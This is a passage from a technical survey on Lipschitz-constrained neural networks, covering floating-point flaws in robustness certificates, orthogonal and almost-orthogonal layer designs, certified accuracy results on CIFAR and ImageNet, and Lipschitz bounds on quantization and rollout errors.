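The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers. In practice, networks round after every operation, and rounding can make the outputs for two almost identical inputs differ by a fixed amount. The rounded network is therefore not Lipschitz for any L.

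In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from the verified program for networks running in float32, a standard 32-bit number format. They occurred at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, a search over images with whole-number brightness levels found none.

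Murray then built models where rounding errors do matter. He added a million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and changed the output biases to cancel the effect. The Lipschitz bounds don't depend on the biases, so they stayed the same. But float32 can represent numbers near a million only in steps of 1/16, so the rounding errors became large compared with the scores. The model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 model produced 370 false certificates.

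His corrected check certifies a prediction only if, for every rival class,

margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where L is the constant of the score difference. E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the margin at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε. Both terms are necessary because the Lipschitz bound compares exact margins, while the software sees only rounded ones. The table shows the share of test images that each check certifies. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

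| Dataset | L2 radius | Rounding ignored | Corrected check | Corrected check with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, a second run of the network in a more precise 64-bit format tightens the limits on the rounding error. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the inputs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while Lε depends on the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the EMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have the same hidden layers.

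The corrected check rejects all the false certificates he had found. It also takes far less preparation, since computing the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 model took 19.5 seconds with ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and a proven limit on its rounding error, compared with 19 hours with exact fractions. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, the check certified nothing. The method also requires activations that the hardware computes without rounding, such as ReLU, which rules out sigmoid and tanh for now. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

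### Wrong predictions and unsuitable norms

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, whether or not it is correct. The verified program certified 46.12% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified, so more than a fifth of the certified predictions were wrong. On MNIST, the two figures were 95.74% and 95.40%. The percentage of images that are both certified and correctly classified is the certified robust accuracy, which many papers call verified robust accuracy. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy on the same test images after any change up to the stated size.

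The norm may also be a poor measure of the changes expected in the input. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels high, is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the edge one pixel sideways changes 32 pixels by 1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in each of the three colour channels. The L2 distance between the two images is √96 ≈ 9.8, about 70 times the usual radius of 36/255, although any person would call them the same.

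A ball can also include changes that should alter the prediction. If a medical record lists platelets per microlitre and body temperature in degrees, an L2 ball wide enough for normal variation in the platelet count includes every possible temperature. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation, as Murray does for a particle-physics dataset, removes the effect of the units. But a change of one standard deviation then counts equally in every entry, though it may not be equally important in each.

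## Building networks whose constant is known

Ordinary training tends to raise a network's margin and its Lipschitz constant together, and the certified radius depends on their ratio. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a margin of about 0.34 at the same photograph, yet its certified radius is 0.24.

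A better bound on the ordinary network's constant wouldn't help here, because the decision boundary really is 0.07 away. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) reports that an ordinary convolutional network classified 83.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a certified accuracy of 0% at an L2 radius of 36/255. The paper's own network, built to have a constant of 1, classified 71.6% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 64.0% at that radius.

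Shrinking the weights after training doesn't help. Dividing the outputs by 1,000 divides both the Lipschitz constant and the margin by 1,000, so the certified radius stays the same. The constraint has to apply during training, while the weights can still be adjusted to fit the data under it.

Most designs give every layer an L2 constant of at most 1, so the product bound for the whole network is also at most 1. The weight matrices are meant to be orthogonal, which means that they satisfy WᵀW = I and preserve the length of every vector. Since an orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, misalignment between the weight matrices no longer makes the product bound loose.

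### Penalizing the distance from orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and co-authors introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, a gradient step on the penalty replaces W by

W (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

This changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, and approaches 1.

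The other terms in the training loss also affect the weights, so the singular values only end up near 1. If the largest one is 1.02 in each of 50 layers, the product bound is 2.7. A certificate therefore has to use the norms of the final weights instead of assuming a constant of 1.

### Computing the weights from free parameters

A parameterization computes the layer's weights from an unconstrained matrix θ with a formula that guarantees a norm of at most 1. Any optimizer and loss function can be used to train θ.

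Spectral normalization sets a layer's weight matrix to W = θ/‖θ‖, where θ is the unnormalized matrix and ‖θ‖ is its spectral norm. This fixes the largest singular value of W at 1, but the others can be much smaller, so the layer may shrink most changes to its input. Power iteration can also underestimate ‖θ‖, which leaves W with a norm slightly above 1.

The Cayley transform makes all the singular values equal to 1. It starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed, and computes

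W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Because Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of W is also its inverse, so W is orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. For a convolution, the layer applies the formula to one small matrix per frequency, so it has to transform every image into frequencies and back, even after training.

### AOL: dividing each column by the right number

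Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer needs neither a matrix inverse nor power iteration. It divides column i of an unconstrained matrix P by √Tᵢ, where Tᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP.

The result W has spectral norm at most 1. For any vector v, let wᵢ = vᵢ/√Tᵢ, so that Wv = Pw. Then:

1. The squared length of Wv is the sum of Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all i and j.
2. Replacing every factor by its absolute value can't lower this sum.
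3. Since |wᵢ||wⱼ| ≤ ½(wᵢ² + wⱼ²) and M is symmetric, the sum is at most T₁w₁² + T₂w₂² + …
4. Each term Tᵢwᵢ² equals vᵢ², so the total is the squared length of v.

The argument uses diagonal dominance. If T is the diagonal matrix of the row sums, then each diagonal entry of T − M equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues.

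For the first weight matrix of the small network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), so the row sums are 3 and 6. Dividing the columns by √3 and √6 gives a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.71. Spectral normalization gives 1 and 0.57, which shrinks one direction more.

The norm can also be below 1. If P has three columns of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, every row sum is 2 and the final norm is 0.87. If the columns are perpendicular, all the singular values are 1. Smaller norms mean smaller margins, so training favours nearly perpendicular columns. Prach and Lampert found that WᵀW was close to the identity in a trained layer.

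For convolutions, AOL computes one factor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself. The amount of computation this takes doesn't depend on the image size, and the guarantee also holds for images padded with zeros. After training, the factors become part of the weights, so predictions take no extra time.

### Layers from semidefinite conditions

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, SLL, is a residual block that computes

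x − 2WT⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where T is a diagonal matrix for which T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. The row sums from AOL are one valid choice, and SLL adds trainable factors to them. The triangle inequality gives a constant of 3 for this block, but the true constant is at most 1. Its Jacobian is I − 2WT⁻¹DWᵀ, where D holds the ReLU slopes. By the AOL argument, the eigenvalues of WT⁻¹Wᵀ lie between 0 and 1, and slopes between 0 and 1 keep those of WT⁻¹DWᵀ in the same range. The Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so it never lengthens a vector. The convex potential layer, CPL, is the special case in which T is ‖W‖² times the identity.

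Sandwich layers build the whole LipSDP condition into the weights. As Kuang and colleagues describe it, each layer computes

√2 AᵀΨ ReLU(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and a version of the Cayley transform ensures that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Training can then search among the networks for which LipSDP proves the chosen bound, without solving a semidefinite program.

An SLL block has only one hidden layer. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, extend the approach to residual blocks with several hidden layers. They factor the block's matrix condition into triangular and diagonal parts, then choose weights that keep every diagonal part positive. They report accuracy 3% to 13% higher than SLL's on 121 datasets from the UCI collection, but this is weak evidence of how the method would perform on large image classifiers.

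### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

The formulas above run in every training step, and the optimizer has to differentiate through them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead start from orthogonal matrices and change the update so that the matrices stay orthogonal:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G at the current matrix W.
2. Keep only A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW), which describes the directions that preserve orthogonality.
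3. Replace W by W · exp(−ηA), where η is the step size.

The exponential of a matrix that changes sign when transposed is orthogonal, so the new W is orthogonal too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but training large networks takes small steps, for which I − ηA + ½η²A² is a good approximation. This approximation stretches some vectors by up to about two parts in ten million per step in the range where LipNeXt uses it, so LipNeXt resets all singular values of W to 1 at the end of each pass through the data.

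Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, so its constant is only as reliable as the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Hu and colleagues train it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Murray's check for rounding errors certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, so the LipNeXt certificates are best read as applying to exact arithmetic.

Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels. Instead of using kernels, LipNeXt moves some channels one pixel up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the move. Moving a quarter of the channels gave 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% when none moved and 79.0% when all did.

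Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution of one channel with wrapped edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds when the image is at least twice as wide and as high as the kernel, but it can fail for very small images. For example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves distances on a row of three pixels.

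### Why ReLU wastes part of the constant

A certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary only if the score difference can fall at the full rate the constant allows. The gradient must therefore keep its length as it passes back through the layers. ReLU sets the gradient's entries to zero for units that are off, and if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the layers it passes through next cannot restore the lost length.

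Keeping the spectral norm of every weight matrix at most 1 limits what a network can represent if its activation acts on each entry separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The network therefore can't represent |x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0 but isn't linear. The usual formula, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two weight matrices of norm √2, and dividing each by √2 to meet the limit gives |x|/2.

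Anil and colleagues instead use GroupSort, which extends MaxMin from pairs to groups of any size. Sorting only rearranges entries, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of the gradient. A two-layer network with MaxMin can compute |x| exactly. The first layer maps x to x/√2 and −x/√2, which MaxMin sorts into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The second layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both weight matrices have L2 norm 1.

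Anil and colleagues show that if a network with constrained weights has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, we can replace each weight matrix with an orthogonal one, whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the network's function.

Residual layers are another solution, because the skip connection carries the gradient past the ReLU. With one input and W = 1, a CPL layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|.

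### Which functions these networks can approximate

A network with constant 1 can't approximate a steeper function, but ideally it could approximate every function with constant at most 1. Anil and colleagues adapt a classical result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, to this question. On a closed and bounded region, a family of functions with constant at most 1 can approximate every other such function if it meets two conditions:

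- For any two functions f and g in the family, max(f, g) and min(f, g) are also in it.
- For any two points, and any two values no farther apart than the points, some function in the family takes those values there.

To build max(f, g), we can run the two networks side by side and sort their outputs. This works well under the L∞ constraint, which limits the absolute row sums, because stacking one network's rows on the other's doesn't change any row sum. Under L2, two first layers that each have norm 1 may have norm √2 when stacked, because both take the same input. Brau and colleagues note that the GroupSort result is for L∞ and doesn't transfer immediately to L2.

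A mixed constraint on the weights bounds the L2 constant of a GroupSort network with one output. Each row of the first matrix has Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices sum to at most 1. Since GroupSort never increases L∞ distances, the network's L2 constant is at most 1. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses a mixed norm of this kind. The guarantee is weaker with several outputs. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) notes that if each of d outputs has constant K, the L2 constant of the whole network may be as large as √d · K.

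Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved the L2 result for residual ReLU networks with one output. Their layers have the same form as CPL, and a single layer can turn the pair (f, g) into (max(f, g), min(f, g)). Their first theorem covers networks whose initial linear map has an unconstrained norm, but excludes any network whose constant exceeds 1, a condition that is hard to enforce in training. The second avoids this problem by placing norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers, and it needs only a fixed width. Murari and colleagues say their density result also extends to several outputs, but a year later Brau and colleagues called that case unknown. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

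### Networks built for L∞ and L1

Anil and colleagues build networks with an L∞ constant of at most 1 by projecting each weight matrix so that the absolute values in each row sum to at most 1, and using GroupSort between the layers. To certify a prediction against input changes of size ε, a network with constant K needs a margin above 2Kε, but their paper gives the condition as a margin above Kε/2. For example, if the scores for two classes are x and −x, then K = 1 and the margin at x = 1 is 2. The class changes at a distance of 1, but the printed condition would certify any distance below 4.

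L∞-distance networks need no constraint on the weights. Each unit computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the L∞ distance from its input x to a trained vector w, plus a bias b. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some L∞ distance changes this value by at most the same amount. A layer of such units therefore has an L∞ constant of at most 1, and so does a stack of layers. These networks are difficult to train because the L∞ distance depends only on the entry where x and w differ most, so each unit passes a gradient to just one of its inputs at a time.

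For L1, the absolute values in each column of a weight matrix must sum to at most 1, and GroupSort works here too. Distance units are harder to adapt because the L1 norm adds up the changes in all outputs, so a layer of n units that measure L1 distance can have a constant of n. Special L1 designs are also less necessary, since an L2 certificate covers every change whose L1 norm is within the same radius.

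### Training for a large margin

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is no use if the margins are close to zero. A network with constant 1 needs a margin above √2 · ε to certify robustness within an L2 radius of ε. The hinge loss penalizes any shortfall directly. Prach and Lampert use a smoother version, which subtracts an offset u from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and computes the usual cross-entropy loss. To get a low loss, the network has to score the correct class higher than the others by more than u.

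Later losses are designed to focus training where margins are small. EMMA sets the offset according to the rival classes that are close, and the logit-annealing loss gives less weight to images whose margins are already large.

The table shows how the offset affected Prach and Lampert's smallest AOL network on CIFAR-10. The first column gives u/√2, the radius corresponding to the offset.

| Target radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | At 1 |
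|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | **79.8%** | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | **63.0%** | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | **55.0%** | **47.9%** | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | **30.8%** |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, falls steadily as the target grows. Certified accuracy is highest when the target is larger than the test radius. For example, a target of 4 gave the best result at radius 1. Prach and Lampert raised the temperature along with the offset, so the table shows their combined effect.

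### Certified accuracy in 2026

LipNeXt has the best published results in most of Hu and colleagues' comparisons. They compare it with BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025 that builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections. All radii are measured in the L2 norm.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
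| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
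| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding training images from a diffusion model largely fixes it, raising the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. A 512-million-parameter network reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% certified accuracy at the three radii. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 63.6% clean and 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3% certified.

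The training data seems to matter more than the choice of layer. Seven earlier designs, including Cayley, SLL and BRONet, reached certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 when trained with generated images. Without those images BRONet reached 70.6%, so the extra data improved it by more than the gap between the best and worst designs. Each added image helps less as the training set grows, though. Brau and colleagues cite a later measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

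ImageNet is much harder, with 1,000 classes and larger images. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii below. LiResNet is an earlier residual network whose training penalizes its Lipschitz bound.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
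| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead in certified accuracy of the BRONet trained with generated images, although it has more than 20 times as many parameters. Its advantage at radius 1 is clearer, but that comparison is with a much smaller network. In a separate test on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt quadrupled. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width brought no improvement.

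### Cosine and sine pairs with a penalized product

Kuang and colleagues return to the plain product bound and choose an activation that should make it tighter. Each unit takes an input x and outputs both cos x and sin x. The slopes of these outputs are −sin x and cos x, and sin²x + cos²x = 1, so a small change in x always produces an output change of the same L2 length. As a result, no unit can be dead, and the activation never shrinks the gradient.

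Pairing sine with cosine also makes biases unnecessary, because sin(x + b) = cos b · sin x + sin b · cos x. If two sine units would cancel because of their biases, the corresponding output weights are zero, and the layer's norm includes the effect. Each unit has a trainable scale λ and returns λcos(x/λ) and λsin(x/λ). Changing λ changes the function but not the bound.

Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps, the algorithm multiplies μ by the current bound divided by the target, so μ grows while the bound is above the target. The bound can still end above the target, as it did for one of the ten final networks in the experiment below, which had a bound of 77.6 for a target of 77.4.

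The experiment used MNIST classifiers with hidden layers of 100 units and ten target Lipschitz constants between 10 and 100. The cosine–sine networks had the lowest training loss at the seven largest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest. At a target of 100, their loss was 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, the best of the four earlier designs. The losses were around 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to margins of about 18 if one rival class dominates, and a factor of 2.5 changes such a margin by only about 0.9. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, and Kuang and colleagues report no certified accuracy.

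They also trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. With 8 to 128 numbers per image, the cosine–sine networks had a reconstruction error 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. The earlier Lipschitz designs did about as well as PCA or worse.

The comparison with PCA isn't quite even, because PCA has a constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm, while the networks had a constant of at most 1 in a norm learned during training and may have a constant above 1 in the Euclidean norm. The comparison with the other Lipschitz networks is fairer because they used learned norms too, although a cosine–sine layer has about twice as many weights as a ReLU layer of the same width. The autoencoder results come from a single random seed. Both experiments used only MNIST, so they don't show whether the method would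 compete with LipNeXt on larger images.

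## From approximation and rounding errors to output error

A certified radius is based on how much one network's outputs can differ between two inputs. Lipschitz constants can also help bound the difference between two functions at the same input, such as a network and a copy with rounded weights, or a network and the physical process it models.

### Errors that enter at each layer

Suppose a chip computes every layer with a small error. Let e_k be the distance between the exact output of layer k and the output the chip produces. On the chip, layer k starts from an input that is already wrong by e_(k−1), and even an exact layer could stretch this error to L_k · e_(k−1). The chip then adds a new error of at most ε_k. By the triangle inequality,

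e_k ≤ L_k · e_(k−1) + ε_k

For three layers with constants 2, 3 and 1.5, an exact input and a new error of 0.01 per layer, this gives:

1. e₁ ≤ 2 · 0 + 0.01 = 0.01
2. e₂ ≤ 3 · 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04
3. e₃ ≤ 1.5 · 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.07

An error in one layer can be amplified only by the layers after it. The first layer's error contributes 0.045 to the total, the second layer's 0.015 and the third layer's 0.01. An input error of 0.01 would pass through all three layers and add another 0.09. Multiplying the later layers' Lipschitz constants can make the bound loose, but we can tighten it by replacing their product with any smaller upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of those layers combined.

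If a chip rounds every activation to the nearest multiple of s, it changes each entry by at most s/2. In a layer with n units, rounding therefore adds an error of at most s/2 in L∞, √n · s/2 in L2 and n · s/2 in L1. With 100 units and s = 0.02, these bounds are 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

Of the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, L∞ gives the smallest error, but the Lipschitz constant that multiplies the error also depends on the norm. In the small network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), an error of up to 0.01 in each hidden activation changes the output by at most 0.02, and all three norms give this bound because the output weights are equal. If the second output weight were 0, the output would change by at most 0.01. The L∞ bound would still be 0.01, but the L2 bound would be about 0.014 and the L1 bound 0.02.

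The limit s/2 does not hold for activations outside the range the chip can store. If the largest storable value is 10, an activation of 14 is stored as 10, an error of 4. A broken unit that always outputs 0 adds an error as large as its normal output. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) derives bounds for such failures from matrix norms and from absolute weights, but finds them pessimistic and analyzes the average error instead.

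### Changed weights

Quantization often rounds the weights as well, for example to 4 bits each, to save memory. Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, split the resulting error into two parts. If a layer with weights W receives h in the original network, and the same layer with rounded weights W′ receives h′ in the quantized one, then

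Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′

The first term is the error carried over from earlier layers, and the second is the error this layer adds. Taking norms gives the earlier recursion, with L_k = ‖W‖ and ε_k = ‖W − W′‖ · ‖h′‖. Houache and colleagues write it for layers without biases or activations. The bound also holds with unchanged biases, which cancel, and with ReLU, which can't increase the distance between its inputs.

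The new error grows with the size of h′, and therefore usually with the size of the input. For example, replacing the network f(x) = x with 0.99x causes an error of 0.01 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 1,000. This error is unbounded over all inputs, so a guarantee can cover only a bounded region.

*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) derives the same kind of bound by quantizing the layers one at a time, starting at the input. This produces a chain of hybrid networks that leads from the original to the fully quantized one. Neighbours in the chain differ in only one layer k, and both feed it the same input h′. Their outputs after that layer differ by at most ‖W_k − W′_k‖ · ‖h′‖, and the remaining layers are identical in both. Adding up the differences along the chain gives

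output error ≤ sum over k of (constant of the layers after k) · ‖W_k − W′_k‖ · ‖input to layer k‖

where the last factor comes from the quantized network. This is called a telescoping bound, because the hybrid networks cancel when we add the differences. Rounded activations only add one more term per layer.

The choice of norm affects all three factors. Suppose rounding changes each first-layer weight of the small network by at most 0.05. The difference matrix then has norm at most 0.1 in L1, L2 and L∞, but the bounds at the input (3, 1) still differ:

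| Norm | Weight change | Input size | Second layer | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| L2 | 0.1 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |

The true worst case is 0.40, which occurs when every weight rises by 0.05. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) uses the limit on each weight directly. If each weight in the first layer can change by ε, each hidden unit's input changes by at most ε times the L1 norm of the network's input. Each later matrix then multiplies the largest error in any entry by at most its largest absolute row sum. For the small network, this gives 0.05 · 4 · 2 = 0.40, so mixing two norms can give a tighter bound than using L∞ throughout.

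A smaller bound doesn't always mean a smaller error. Quantization Error Propagation (QEP) adjusts each layer's weights before rounding them, to compensate for errors in earlier layers. Its published guarantee, presented as proof that the correction reduces the final error, compares Lipschitz upper bounds with and without the correction. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) shows that, for fixed rounding errors, this inference can fail even in a network with two layers of one weight each.

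For example, suppose both weights are 1, and rounding adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Without a correction, the network returns 1.1 · 0.9 · x = 0.99x. A full correction changes the second weight to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 before rounding subtracts 0.1, and the network returns 0.89x. The correction increases the output error because it removes the effect of only the first rounding error, which would otherwise nearly cancel the second.

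### Bounds and measured quantization errors

*Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020) compared worst-case bounds with observed errors on 100 random two-layer networks, at five levels of quantization. The largest bounds tended to be close to the largest observed error, although the paper reports large gaps between matched bounds and errors. Bounds and errors fell at similar rates from one level to the next. Because the bounds get looser with depth, these results from two-layer networks are weak evidence about deep networks.

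Houache and colleagues consider deterministic bounds too pessimistic for real data, because few inputs reach the worst-case stretch at every layer. They replace each matrix norm with the actual stretch for a given input, so the upper limit on the error varies by input. If this limit has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output error is at most μ + 9.95σ for at least 99% of inputs. The guarantee requires the true mean and variance, so it may not hold when these are estimated from a small set of sample images.

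The paper also uses the new error at each layer to decide how many bits that layer's weights should get. A network with 36 layers and six possible precisions per layer has about 10²⁸ combinations, so testing them all is impossible. Its algorithm instead scores the layers in one pass per sample image, then lowers the precision where doing so adds the least error. The scores don't bound the output error, but on an image-denoising network with an average of 4 bits per weight, the algorithm matched or beat earlier methods and chose the precisions 28 to 2,570 times faster.

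*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) proves error bounds over a box of inputs without using Lipschitz constants. The method encloses the possible values at each layer of the original and quantized networks in zonotopes, then subtracts one network's final zonotope from the other's. A zonotope records which entries vary together, so the bounds can account for errors that cancel in later layers.

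The quantized network rounds its activations to whole numbers and then clamps them to the allowed range. Debbas and colleagues enclose both operations in a single strip between two parallel lines. For an input between −3 and 5 and an allowed range of 0 to 10, this strip is 2.33 high, whereas separate strips for rounding and clamping have a combined height of 2.75.

The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a standard set of small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For the two smallest input regions, zonotopes with added linear constraints gave an average error range 70–85% narrower than an earlier symbolic method did, in 65–80% less time. The earlier method gave tighter bounds on larger regions. Plain zonotopes gave looser bounds but were on average nearly 300 times faster than the earlier method.

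### Testing finitely many points

Lipschitz constants can turn a finite set of tests into a guarantee for every input. Suppose a network f approximates a target function t, and every input x lies within h of a tested point p. Between x and p, the network's output changes by at most L_network · h and the target by at most L_target · h. Therefore

|f(x) − t(x)| ≤ largest tested error + (L_target + L_network) · h

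If the target's Lipschitz constant is 3, the network's is 5, every input is within h = 0.01 of a tested input, and the largest tested error is 0.02, then the error is at most 0.02 + (3 + 5) · 0.01 = 0.10 everywhere.

The number of tests grows exponentially with the input dimension d. In L∞, each test covers a cube of side 2h = 0.02, so covering the unit cube takes 50 points per coordinate, or 50^d in total. That is 2,500 points for d = 2 and about 10¹⁷ for d = 10. If 3 and 5 are L2 constants, h must also be an L2 distance. On the same ten-dimensional grid, an input can be up to √10 · 0.01 ≈ 0.032 from the nearest tested point, so the bound rises to 0.27.

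We must also know the target's constant. Suppose the target equals the network at every tested point but has a spike of height 1 and half-width 0.005 between two of them. The error is then 0 at every tested point but reaches 1 at the spike. The spike has a slope of 200, which can't be detected from the test results. Measurements alone can't provide an upper bound on the target's constant, but a physical law may, and if the target is another network, such as the original of a compressed model, we can compute one.

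A small average error guarantees much less than a bound on the largest error, even when the Lipschitz constants are known. If two functions have constants 3 and 5, the error between them can have a slope of up to 8. That error could be a spike of height 1 at the centre of the unit cube that falls to 0 at an L∞ distance of 1/8. Its average over the cube is about 0.02 for two inputs, but only 9 × 10⁻⁸ for ten. With ten inputs, a random test set of 10,000 points misses the spike with 99% probability. Training usually minimizes an average error, so a low training or test loss can't replace a bound on the largest error.

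### Repeated steps

A network that predicts how a system changes over time often takes its own output as its next input. The same recursion applies, with one constant L for every step. Starting from an exact state, with a new error of at most ε per step, the error after n steps is at most

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error bound is about 11.6 after 50 steps. With L = 1 it is 0.5, and with L = 0.9 it stays below 0.1 for any number of steps.

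L can be the Lipschitz constant of either the model or the real system, depending on where ε is measured. If ε bounds the model's one-step error at the states the real system visits, L is the model's constant, which we can bound from its weights. If ε bounds the error at the states the model predicts, L is the real system's constant. In the first case, we can estimate ε from recorded trajectories, but it has to hold at every state the system reaches, including unrecorded ones.

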